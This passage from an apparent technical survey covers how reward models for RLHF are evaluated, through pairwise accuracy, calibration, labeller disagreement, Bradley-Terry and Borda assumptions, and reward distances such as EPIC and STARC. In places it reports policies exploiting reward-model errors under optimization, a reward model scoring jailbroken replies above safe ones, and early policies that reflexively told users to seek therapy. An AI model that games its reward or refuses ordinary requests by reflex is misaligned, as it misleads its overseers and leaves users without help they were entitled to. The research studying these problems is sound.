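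Researchers also used accuracy to compare training methods. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested two methods on nine tasks to learn when learning from comparisons beats imitating good examples. They measured some form of accuracy on each task, and for the Reddit summaries they used pairwise accuracy on 29,000 held-out pairs. A model trained by imitation has no reward score, so they counted it as correct on a pair if it gave the better summary a higher average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

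Learning from comparisons did much better on tasks with many degrees of quality, such as summarization, but made little difference on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as writing code that passes tests. The researchers also improved accuracy by first training the reward model on public signals of preference, such as votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

By 2022 researchers were using accuracy to check whether they had reproduced earlier work. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), a study of how to measure a reward model's confidence, retrained reward models on the Reddit comparisons and got accuracy similar to the original models'. The researchers took this as confirmation of both their training code and the original results.

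Stiennon and colleagues reported accuracies from 57.4% to 67.5% for a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, depending on the summaries in the test. Later researchers got 64.8% with a model of the same size, but they could not make an exact comparison because they did not know which part of the data the original figures came from.

### Better answers, harder pairs

Most of that spread comes from differences between the policies that wrote the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement separately on pairs from three policies, two trained only to imitate human summaries and one trained by reinforcement learning.

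| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two labellers agree | 1.3-billion reward model agrees with labeller | 6.7-billion reward model agrees with labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| Imitation, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% |

Both reward models and people did worst on the summaries from the policy trained by reinforcement learning, although the figure for labellers in that row is uncertain by about 6 points either way. In all three rows, the larger reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as a second labeller did. Its lower accuracy in the last row may therefore be due more to the pairs than to the reward model. This is a problem for anyone using accuracy to predict the results of training, because the pairs most like the trained policy's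 own answers also have the least reliable labels.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on replies from the starting policy, 70% on replies selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on replies from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy also fell on pairs in which both replies had high scores. They suggested this was because the differences between good replies are subtler, the training data contained few such replies, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores.

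To fix this, they retrained the reward model about once a week on comparisons of the latest policies' replies. To check that the new data helped, they trained two policies under identical conditions, using reward models trained on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the starting policy, and the other was an equal mixture of all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixture. The harder pairs were valuable for training even though they lowered the reported accuracy.

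Accuracy can also depend on who supplies the labels. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on labellers outside the training group and found that accuracy fell only slightly. A more expensive check on the policy gave a similar result. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

### Errors hidden in the average

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs designed to expose particular weaknesses. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83.7% of the time, and other people preferred it 85.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people, but when the edit made it shorter, they fell to 66.0% and 76.2%.

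The reward model was therefore biased towards length. Policies trained with it wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of their success. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the largest policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before. The reward model may not be the only cause, since labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries within the permitted range.

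Another test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, and the larger one only 58.4%, even though the larger model was more accurate in every row of the table above. This weakness barely affects accuracy if the test set contains no repeated titles, but a policy trained to get high scores might exploit it.

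Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86% on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which people averaged 75%, but it made some serious errors. The few mistakes it made with great confidence all involved honesty. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation with false details, including the wrong number of electors. The reward model rated the false explanation far higher. Anthropic researchers had written that explanation, while the replies in the training comparisons all came from language models, so it was probably unlike anything the reward model had been trained on.

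A reward model can also lack information about very good answers. To collect comparisons about harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two replies. The conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request. Some early policies responded to almost any sensitive remark by telling the user to seek therapy or professional help. The reward model scored these replies near the top of the harmlessness scale, where it had little data. A reward model can be good at identifying the more harmful of two bad replies and still be unable to distinguish a blanket refusal from a considerate one.

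### Checking the size of the scores

Reinforcement learning uses the size of a score, which pairwise accuracy ignores. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. They grouped pairs of replies by the gap between their scores and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring reply. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, people should choose it in 73% of pairs with a gap of 1 point and 95% of pairs with a gap of 3.

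If a reward model passes this test and someone then triples all its scores, its accuracy stays the same, but pairs that had a gap of 1 now have a gap of 3. The formula predicts success on 95% of those pairs, but the reward model still gets only 73% right, so a calibration check detects the change.

The reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scoring reply won somewhat more often than the gap in scores implied. Bai and colleagues argued that, given this calibration, a rise in reward should lead to a predictable rise in how often people prefer the policy, as long as its replies score within the range they had checked. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to train on the raw score, except that earlier researchers had, and suggested that it might be better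 to punish bad behaviour more heavily.

### Checking the policy

Calibration on held-out pairs has the same limitation as accuracy, because the policy's answers move away from those in the test set during training. A reward model can do well on ordinary pairs and still fail under strong optimization, as an early one for Reddit summaries did. This happens because optimization favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, and these may be rare in the test set.

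Stiennon and colleagues also compared reward models by optimizing against them. They used best-of-n sampling from as many as 2,048 summaries, which requires no reinforcement learning, and people judged the summaries chosen at each value of n. Summaries selected by ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, stopped improving at a smaller n and at a much lower quality than those selected by any of the reward models.

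Askell and colleagues ran a similar test on computer code. They generated 100 attempts at each programming problem, scored them with a reward model trained to recognise correct code, and calculated how often the highest-scoring of k attempts was correct. A reliable reward model should succeed more often as k grows, because it has more attempts to choose from. For some model sizes, the success rate fell at some point as k increased, which the researchers described as a failure of robustness.

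Bai and colleagues devised a test that needed no new human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy using only the first reward model and used the second as an independent check. The two models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores rose above the second's, a sign that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The researchers acknowledged that the test can miss errors that both reward models share.

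To avoid that weakness, they asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the policy saved at different stages of training, and converted the results into Elo ratings. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the reward model's scores imply a rating for each version. The policies improved with training, but considerably less than the scores implied.

Much of the gap arose because the conversations differed. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the human test the competing policies wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues scored the conversations from the human test instead, the predictions moved much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings, though some overestimate remained. They then recalculated the ratings using only which reply the reward model preferred, not its scores. This made little difference,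 so exaggerated score gaps were probably not the main cause of the remaining overestimate.

### The case for accuracy as a proxy

These researchers still saw a need to test the policy as well as measure the reward model's accuracy. Bai and colleagues called the behaviour of their trained policies "more relevant" than the performance of their reward models. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on human judgments of the policy and reported that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time.

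Askell and colleagues predicted that the results of reinforcement learning would improve "roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities". They reasoned that an agent's ability to produce good behaviour should depend closely on the reward model's ability to recognise it.

Touvron and colleagues made the argument more explicitly in their 2023 paper on Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released for download. They called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of their chat model. Researchers had not settled how to evaluate a chat model comprehensively, they argued, but ranking two answers is unambiguous. They expected a better reward model to lead directly to a better chat model, other things being equal.

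The first part of this argument is only half right. Anyone can calculate accuracy from existing labels and get the same result, but the labels are often ambiguous, as the researchers who agreed on only 73% of summaries had found.

The second part depends on what "other things being equal" covers. Reward models can also differ in where they make mistakes and how far apart their scores are, as the earlier example with four answers showed. If the phrase means that all of this stays fixed, the claim is plausible but would be little help to a developer choosing between two reward models.

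Early experiments did support a looser version of the claim. ROUGE agreed with labellers less often than the learned reward models did, and optimizing it produced worse summaries. Bai and colleagues also found that policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on their largest one. But the more accurate measures differed in other ways too. Large reward models are more accurate than small ones, but they may also have better-calibrated scores and fewer errors for a policy to exploit. To measure the effect of accuracy itself, researchers would need to train policies against many reward models whose accuracy and other properties vary independently.

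## The assumptions that came with the Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and then test it by pairwise accuracy, but the two rest on different assumptions. The loss assumes that each answer has one hidden score. This makes preferences transitive, so if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must also tend to prefer A to C. The loss also assumes that labellers' inconsistency is random noise that depends only on the gap between two scores.

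Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumptions. It can be measured for any system that picks a winner, including an AI judge that reads both answers together without scoring either one. But it requires one correct label for each pair, counts every pair equally, and has no natural way to handle ties. It is also informative only if the test pairs resemble those the reward model will be used on.

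### One hidden score and one kind of noise

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one set of assumptions about labellers under which the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Each answer has a fixed true score. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each answer's score, then picks the answer with the higher total. Across labellers, the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair of answers. This distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model.

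The formula can match almost any result for a single pair, because some gap in scores will produce the right percentage. It becomes restrictive with more answers. Burges and colleagues proved that if ten answers are arranged in a line, the nine probabilities for neighbouring answers determine the probabilities for the other 36 pairs. If people's choices on those 36 pairs differ from those predictions, no set of scores will fit all the pairs.

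Preference data for language models rarely allow this check, because each answer in a typical reward-modelling dataset appears in only one comparison. Bradley could test the formula because his tasters had compared the same few products many times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward-modelling data with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. A developer with one comparison per answer has to assume the formula holds and rely on the neural network to generalise from similar texts. Sun and colleagues prove that the network's score gaps will approach the true ones as the data grow, but their proof also assumes the formula is correct.

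### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A reward model that ranks the answers without ties can match the majority on at most two of the three pairs.

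*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts how likely a person is to choose the first. A preference model can represent circular preferences, but it doesn't identify a best answer. The researchers therefore trained the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory. At the equilibrium, no other policy's answers would be preferred to the policy's own more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

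The two approaches differ sharply when the groups are nearly equal. If the first group makes up 34% of people and the other two 33% each, the Bradley-Terry model ranks A slightly ahead, and a policy that maximises the score always answers A. If the shares change to 32%, 34% and 34%, that policy always answers C. The Nash policy changes only slightly, giving A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time in the first case and 32%, 36% and 32% in the second. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that their method better reflects a divided population.

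They also tried it on Reddit summaries, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash policy's summaries to those of a conventional RLHF policy 60% of the time. The researchers did not claim their method was better, because the two policies had learned from different models of preference and the quality of those models could explain the result.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether individual people's preferences form circles. Those of AI judges, which developers often use in place of human labellers, sometimes do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three AI judges on long answers to questions and found that they violated transitivity at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Across 20 language models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models tend to produce fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions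 from Quora. Some circles come from position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer appears first or second.

Other circles may have the same cause as the one in the example. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains the circles in a single model's preferences as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead splits preferences into a transitive part and a circular part. It hypothesises that qualities such as truthfulness belong to the transitive part and stylistic qualities such as brevity to the circular part.

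These results suggest that circles are a modest and shrinking problem for AI judges. They don't show how common circles are among people. Even when a crowd's preferences form no circles, a single score can misrepresent them.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they were following. They proved that if comparisons cover all pairs of answers equally, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks the answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer, and it corresponds to the voting rule of the same name. Zermelo's result for balanced chess tournaments was much the same.

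The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three of five people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head-to-head, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, although only 40% do. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting.

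Here the training loss and the accuracy score rank reward models differently. The order B, A, C minimises the loss and matches 67% of individual choices, while the order A, B, C has a higher loss but matches 73%.

A reward model can also score high on accuracy while preferring the response that is worse for users on average, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on applying to college, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families. They each lose 1 point because the information wastes a little of their time, while the other users each gain 10 points. On average, including it gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, but 80% of the labels say to leave it out. A reward model that learns to leave it out agrees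 with 80% of the individual labels and with every majority label, while one that includes it would appear to be badly wrong.

The Borda count and the average benefit rank answers in the same order if hidden context scatters people's opinions in the same way around every answer. That condition fails here because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that even unlimited comparisons do not always contain enough information to recover the average benefit, so a better algorithm cannot fully solve the problem. The Borda rule also gives labellers a reason to lie. In the table, the three people who prefer A could move it into first place by claiming to prefer C to B.

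The researchers tested their ideas on comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. Half the labels mark the more helpful reply and half mark the more harmless one, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no input showing which criterion the labeller used. The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs and how often it scored a harmful reply above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, a request designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

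Some of their reward models were distributional, meaning they predicted a range of possible scores for each reply. The researchers could then use the average of that range or, more cautiously, a score near the bottom.

| Reward model | Training labels | Accuracy on helpfulness | Prefers the jailbroken reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 49.5% | 3.7% |
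| Standard | Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The most accurate reward model gave the higher score to the jailbroken reply more than half the time. The last two rows have identical accuracy, but the cautious score cut the rate of harmful choices by more than half. A jailbroken reply is often more helpful in the narrow sense but much more harmful, so its scores differ widely between labels made for different purposes. The cautious score penalises that disagreement.

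### Pairs without a right label

Developers often treat disagreement among labellers as error and take a majority vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people labelled each pair. Labellers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

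The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why the labellers disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the labellers had to choose between a 356-word reply and a 53-word one to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. Mistakes in the answers, which some labellers may miss or consider unimportant, contributed to only 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what people wanted, and hiring more careful labellers would not remove it.

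An ideal reward model would give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored such pairs about as far apart as pairs on which people agreed. They then trained reward models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average, and tested whether these models could identify divisive pairs. A model's score on this test was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. On MultiPref, a standard Bradley-Terry model had a preference accuracy of 66.3% but scored 0.46 on the test, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their best model had nearly the same accuracy, 66.4%, but scored 0.62.

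*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work by training a reward model on the share of labellers who chose each answer, instead of on a single winner. The model predicts both an average score and a standard deviation.

The right label can also depend on whom the developer hires to choose it. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzes MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A reward model that matched the experts on all of those pairs would therefore have an accuracy of at most 90.8% against the crowdworkers' labels.

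These differences mostly cancelled out when Jha used the labels to rank the six language models that had written the answers, and both groups' labels gave the same ranking. But Jha calculated that a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing. Three AI judges each agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so labels from an AI judge do not settle whose opinion should count.

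Some benchmark developers discard the samples that annotators disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a winner. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates ranked research reports. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the developers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. The remaining pairs come closer to having one right label, but the test no longer covers the kinds of questions that divided the annotators, which users will still ask.

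*TASTE* (2026) keeps the disputed pairs and calculates how accurate a model can be with them included. Its five-person panels judged AI-generated graphic designs and split three to two on 47% of pairs. A typical rater agreed with the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. A model that matched every larger majority and guessed on the three-to-two votes would score 76.7%. *TASTE* therefore treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as a sign of a mistake, such as test labels leaking into the training set.

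*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) questions whether some labels express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently a few months later. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Even perfectly consistent labellers can measure different things, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

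They accept that the usual approach is reasonable when labellers share an understanding of the question, have stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions, but judgments about politics, harm or emotional support are much less likely to meet them.

### How wrong labels shrink real differences

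Suppose that every pair does have a right answer and that labels match it with probability q. A reward model puts the pair in the true order with probability a, its true accuracy. It agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With q = 0.75, a perfect reward model scores only 75%. One that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, so a ten-point difference in true accuracy becomes a five-point difference in score. In general, label errors multiply every difference by 2q − 1, so the ranking of reward models stays the same but is harder to detect. To measure a difference half as large with the same confidence, a developer needs about four times as many pairs.

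Developers can estimate q from how often labellers agree. Two independent labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 73% agreement among researchers in the work on Reddit summaries would imply that each was right about 84% of the time. A ten-point difference would then shrink to about seven points. This calculation assumes that all disagreement comes from error, which the evidence on length and vague prompts contradicts.

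Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Sun and colleagues reasonably assume that labellers make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. In one of their examples, the true scores of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and labellers choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula. Labels are right 67.5% of the time if the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and 84% if it is about 3.

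A reward model is likely to make more mistakes on close pairs too, which can hide even more of the difference. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with labels that are right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with labels that are right 55% of the time. A perfect reward model still scores 75%. A reward model that gets every easy pair right but only 80% of the hard ones has a true accuracy of 90%, as before, but scores 74%. The ten-point difference in true accuracy becomes a one-point difference in the score.

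If a reward model shares the labellers' mistakes, measured accuracy can rank reward models in the wrong order. Suppose labellers choose the longer answer on some pairs where the shorter one is better, and this makes 25% of the labels wrong. A reward model that learned the same bias could score 100%, although its true accuracy is 75%. A perfect reward model would score 75%. Shared mistakes are a serious possibility because reward models learn from the same kind of labels that developers use to test them.

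### Ideas borrowed from economics and engineering

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces many of these problems to the history of the ideas that RLHF combines. One source is utility theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions, including transitivity, acts as if maximising the average value of a numerical score. The theorem concerns a single decision-maker. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, have shown that no method can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

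The other source is control engineering, from which reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can define success exactly. RLHF applies the same optimization methods to a score that summarises many people's opinions of texts, where nobody can define success exactly.

Lambert and colleagues distinguish assumptions with some theoretical support from presumptions that practitioners have adopted by habit. These presumptions include the beliefs that pairwise choices are a suitable basis for human values, that one model can represent many people's preferences, and that changes in those preferences over time do no harm.

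They also criticise the usual test of a reward model, its agreement with held-out labels. An overall agreement rate of 60% to 75% is unlikely to reveal conflicts between groups of labellers, and it gives a question about healthcare the same weight as one about food. They propose separate tests for different abilities, such as reasoning and factual accuracy, and for texts that receive unexpectedly high or low scores. They also want researchers to check whether a policy performs best when the reward model's accuracy peaks.

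Their paper makes a historical argument and lists questions, but it has no experiments showing how much harm the presumptions do. The jailbreak results published two months later support one part of the argument, because reward models with the same accuracy on ordinary requests behaved very differently on dangerous ones. Those results also show the risk of a test set that leaves out situations a deployed system will face. The treatment of ties matters less, and benchmark designers can handle it with a scoring rule.

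### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues offer a partial defence of accuracy. They argue that developers want reward models to find good answers, so the scores only need to put answers in the right order, without predicting how many people will prefer an answer. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward will do, because the answer with the highest score is still the best one. Sun and colleagues call getting the order right "order consistency" and propose it as the main goal of reward modelling. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to pursue it. They also propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison.

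This argument assumes that a true reward exists, which rules out circular preferences and leaves open whose preferences the reward represents. It also assumes that labellers are right at least half the time, and more often as the gap in quality grows. Finally, it assumes that the optimization method depends only on the order of the scores. This is true of best-of-n sampling, but RLHF with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, as the earlier example of a perfectly accurate reward model with tiny score gaps showed.

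The order must also be almost completely right. Developers can't observe the true order, only the labels, but Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the labels will also agree with the true order. Their theorem applies only when agreement with the labels exceeds 85%, and a useful guarantee requires far more. For example, if a reward model agrees with 99.75% of labels, and labellers are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees that the model puts at least 75% of pairs in the true order. Reward models that agree with only 60% to 75% of labels may still order most pairs correctly, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

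*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) obtained a stronger result for imperfect reward models by narrowing the question. It measures a reward model's errors on pairs of answers drawn from the policy and judges the selected answers by their win rate, the chance that they beat an ordinary answer from that policy. If the pairwise error is small and the developer chooses n well, best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate that any selection method could. Too large an n leads to overoptimization.

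They also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward. In the earlier example with four answers, making the worst answer disastrous sharply lowered the average quality of reward model Q's best-of-2 selections but left their win rate unchanged, because the order of the answers stayed the same.

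## 2020 to 2026: distances, retraining tests and optimization curves

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Researchers who trained simulated robots could take it into account, because their simulators had a built-in true reward to compare with a learned one. From 2020 they developed distances between rewards and tests that train a new agent from scratch. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI applied the idea of a known true reward to language models by using one reward model in place of people.

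### EPIC: removing differences that don't matter

The usual test in robotics was to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that this test can make a good reward look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimize it, or a bad reward look good by luck. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

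Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare the two rewards directly, but rewards with very different numbers can call for the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, a common way to speed up training. The designer gives each state s of the environment a potential Φ(s), for example a higher one nearer the goal, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

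γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent gains the bonus by approaching the goal and loses it by moving away. Over a long run the terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first puts each reward R into a standard form that removes any potential shaping:

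C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × mean R(s′, A, S′) − mean R(s, A, S′) − γ × mean R(S, A, S′).

Here a is the action taken, and the means are over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s both fall by 1. The formula subtracts the average, so the two changes cancel. The second term likewise cancels changes to the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant that remains.

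The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of moves. This correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall in proportion. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A reward model for a language model usually scores a finished answer once, so no later rewards follow and γ can be 0. The standard form is then the answer's score minus the average score for that prompt. In the earlier example with four answers, reward model P swapped the two best answers and Q swapped the two worst. With true qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both models are 0.32 from the truth. If the worst answer is disastrous, with a true quality of −20, P's distance is still 0.32 but Q's rises to 0.58, while pairwise accuracy remains 5/6 for both.

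The EPIC distance doesn't detect the problem with reward model R, whose scores had the right proportions but were a thousand times too small. R's distance from the original qualities is 0 because rescaling doesn't affect EPIC. But rescaling matters a great deal in RLHF with a fixed KL penalty.

### How well EPIC predicted training

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several learned rewards with the true one and trained new agents on each. They also designed a reward called Mirage to defeat the test. It matches the true reward almost everywhere but gives a larger reward at a spot that agents rarely visit.

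| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, first version | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, second version | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
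| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Apart from Mirage, the rewards closest to the true one produced the best agents. Measured by EPIC, Mirage looked excellent on random moves, which seldom reached the false goal, but poor once the sample covered more of the maze. Like pairwise accuracy, EPIC therefore cannot detect errors on behaviour that is missing from the sample.

The coverage of the sample also enters EPIC's mathematical guarantee. Gleave and colleagues proved that

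policy regret ≤ 16 K × (size of the true rewards) × D / (1 − γ).

K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. If such a policy makes one of these moves 1,000 times as often as the move appears in the sample, K must be at least 1,000.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC's standard form pairs up states at random, so it includes moves that no agent could make, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was not trained on such moves and may score them arbitrarily. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with DARD, which draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves.

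In one test by Wulfe and colleagues, agents controlled a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on a reward learned from numerical labels earned 82.3, while those trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned 32.8. Measured on random moves, EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one. The researchers also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby moves have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the distance. They did not prove a regret bound.

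Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proposed STARC, a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Unlike EPIC and DARD, STARC distances ignore how rewards vary across an action's possible outcomes if the average is the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for the first outcome and 10 for the second, and another gives 5 for each. Both average 5, so every policy has the same expected reward under either.

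Suppose the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1. STARC guarantees that

true reward lost by choosing policy 2 ≤ U × (best possible − worst possible true reward) × distance,

where U is a constant. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such choice really would be costly. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. This covers every policy, whereas a low average error on test data need not mean low regret.

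EPIC's bound is weaker because it depends on the size of the individual rewards. These can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same, and the bound may then be too loose to rule out even the worst policy. EPIC also has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can have one in all environments, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for one particular environment.

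Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC and 0.873 for another version of STARC. In larger environments, the distances must be estimated, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

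Work on these distances has continued in reinforcement learning. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) used EPIC as a training objective, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) dealt with samples that contain few of the possible moves.

### Training a second agent

Gleave and colleagues learned two of their maze rewards from demonstrations, each alongside an agent. Those original agents did well, earning −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards could guide agents that were already doing roughly the right thing, but could not teach the task to an agent starting from scratch.

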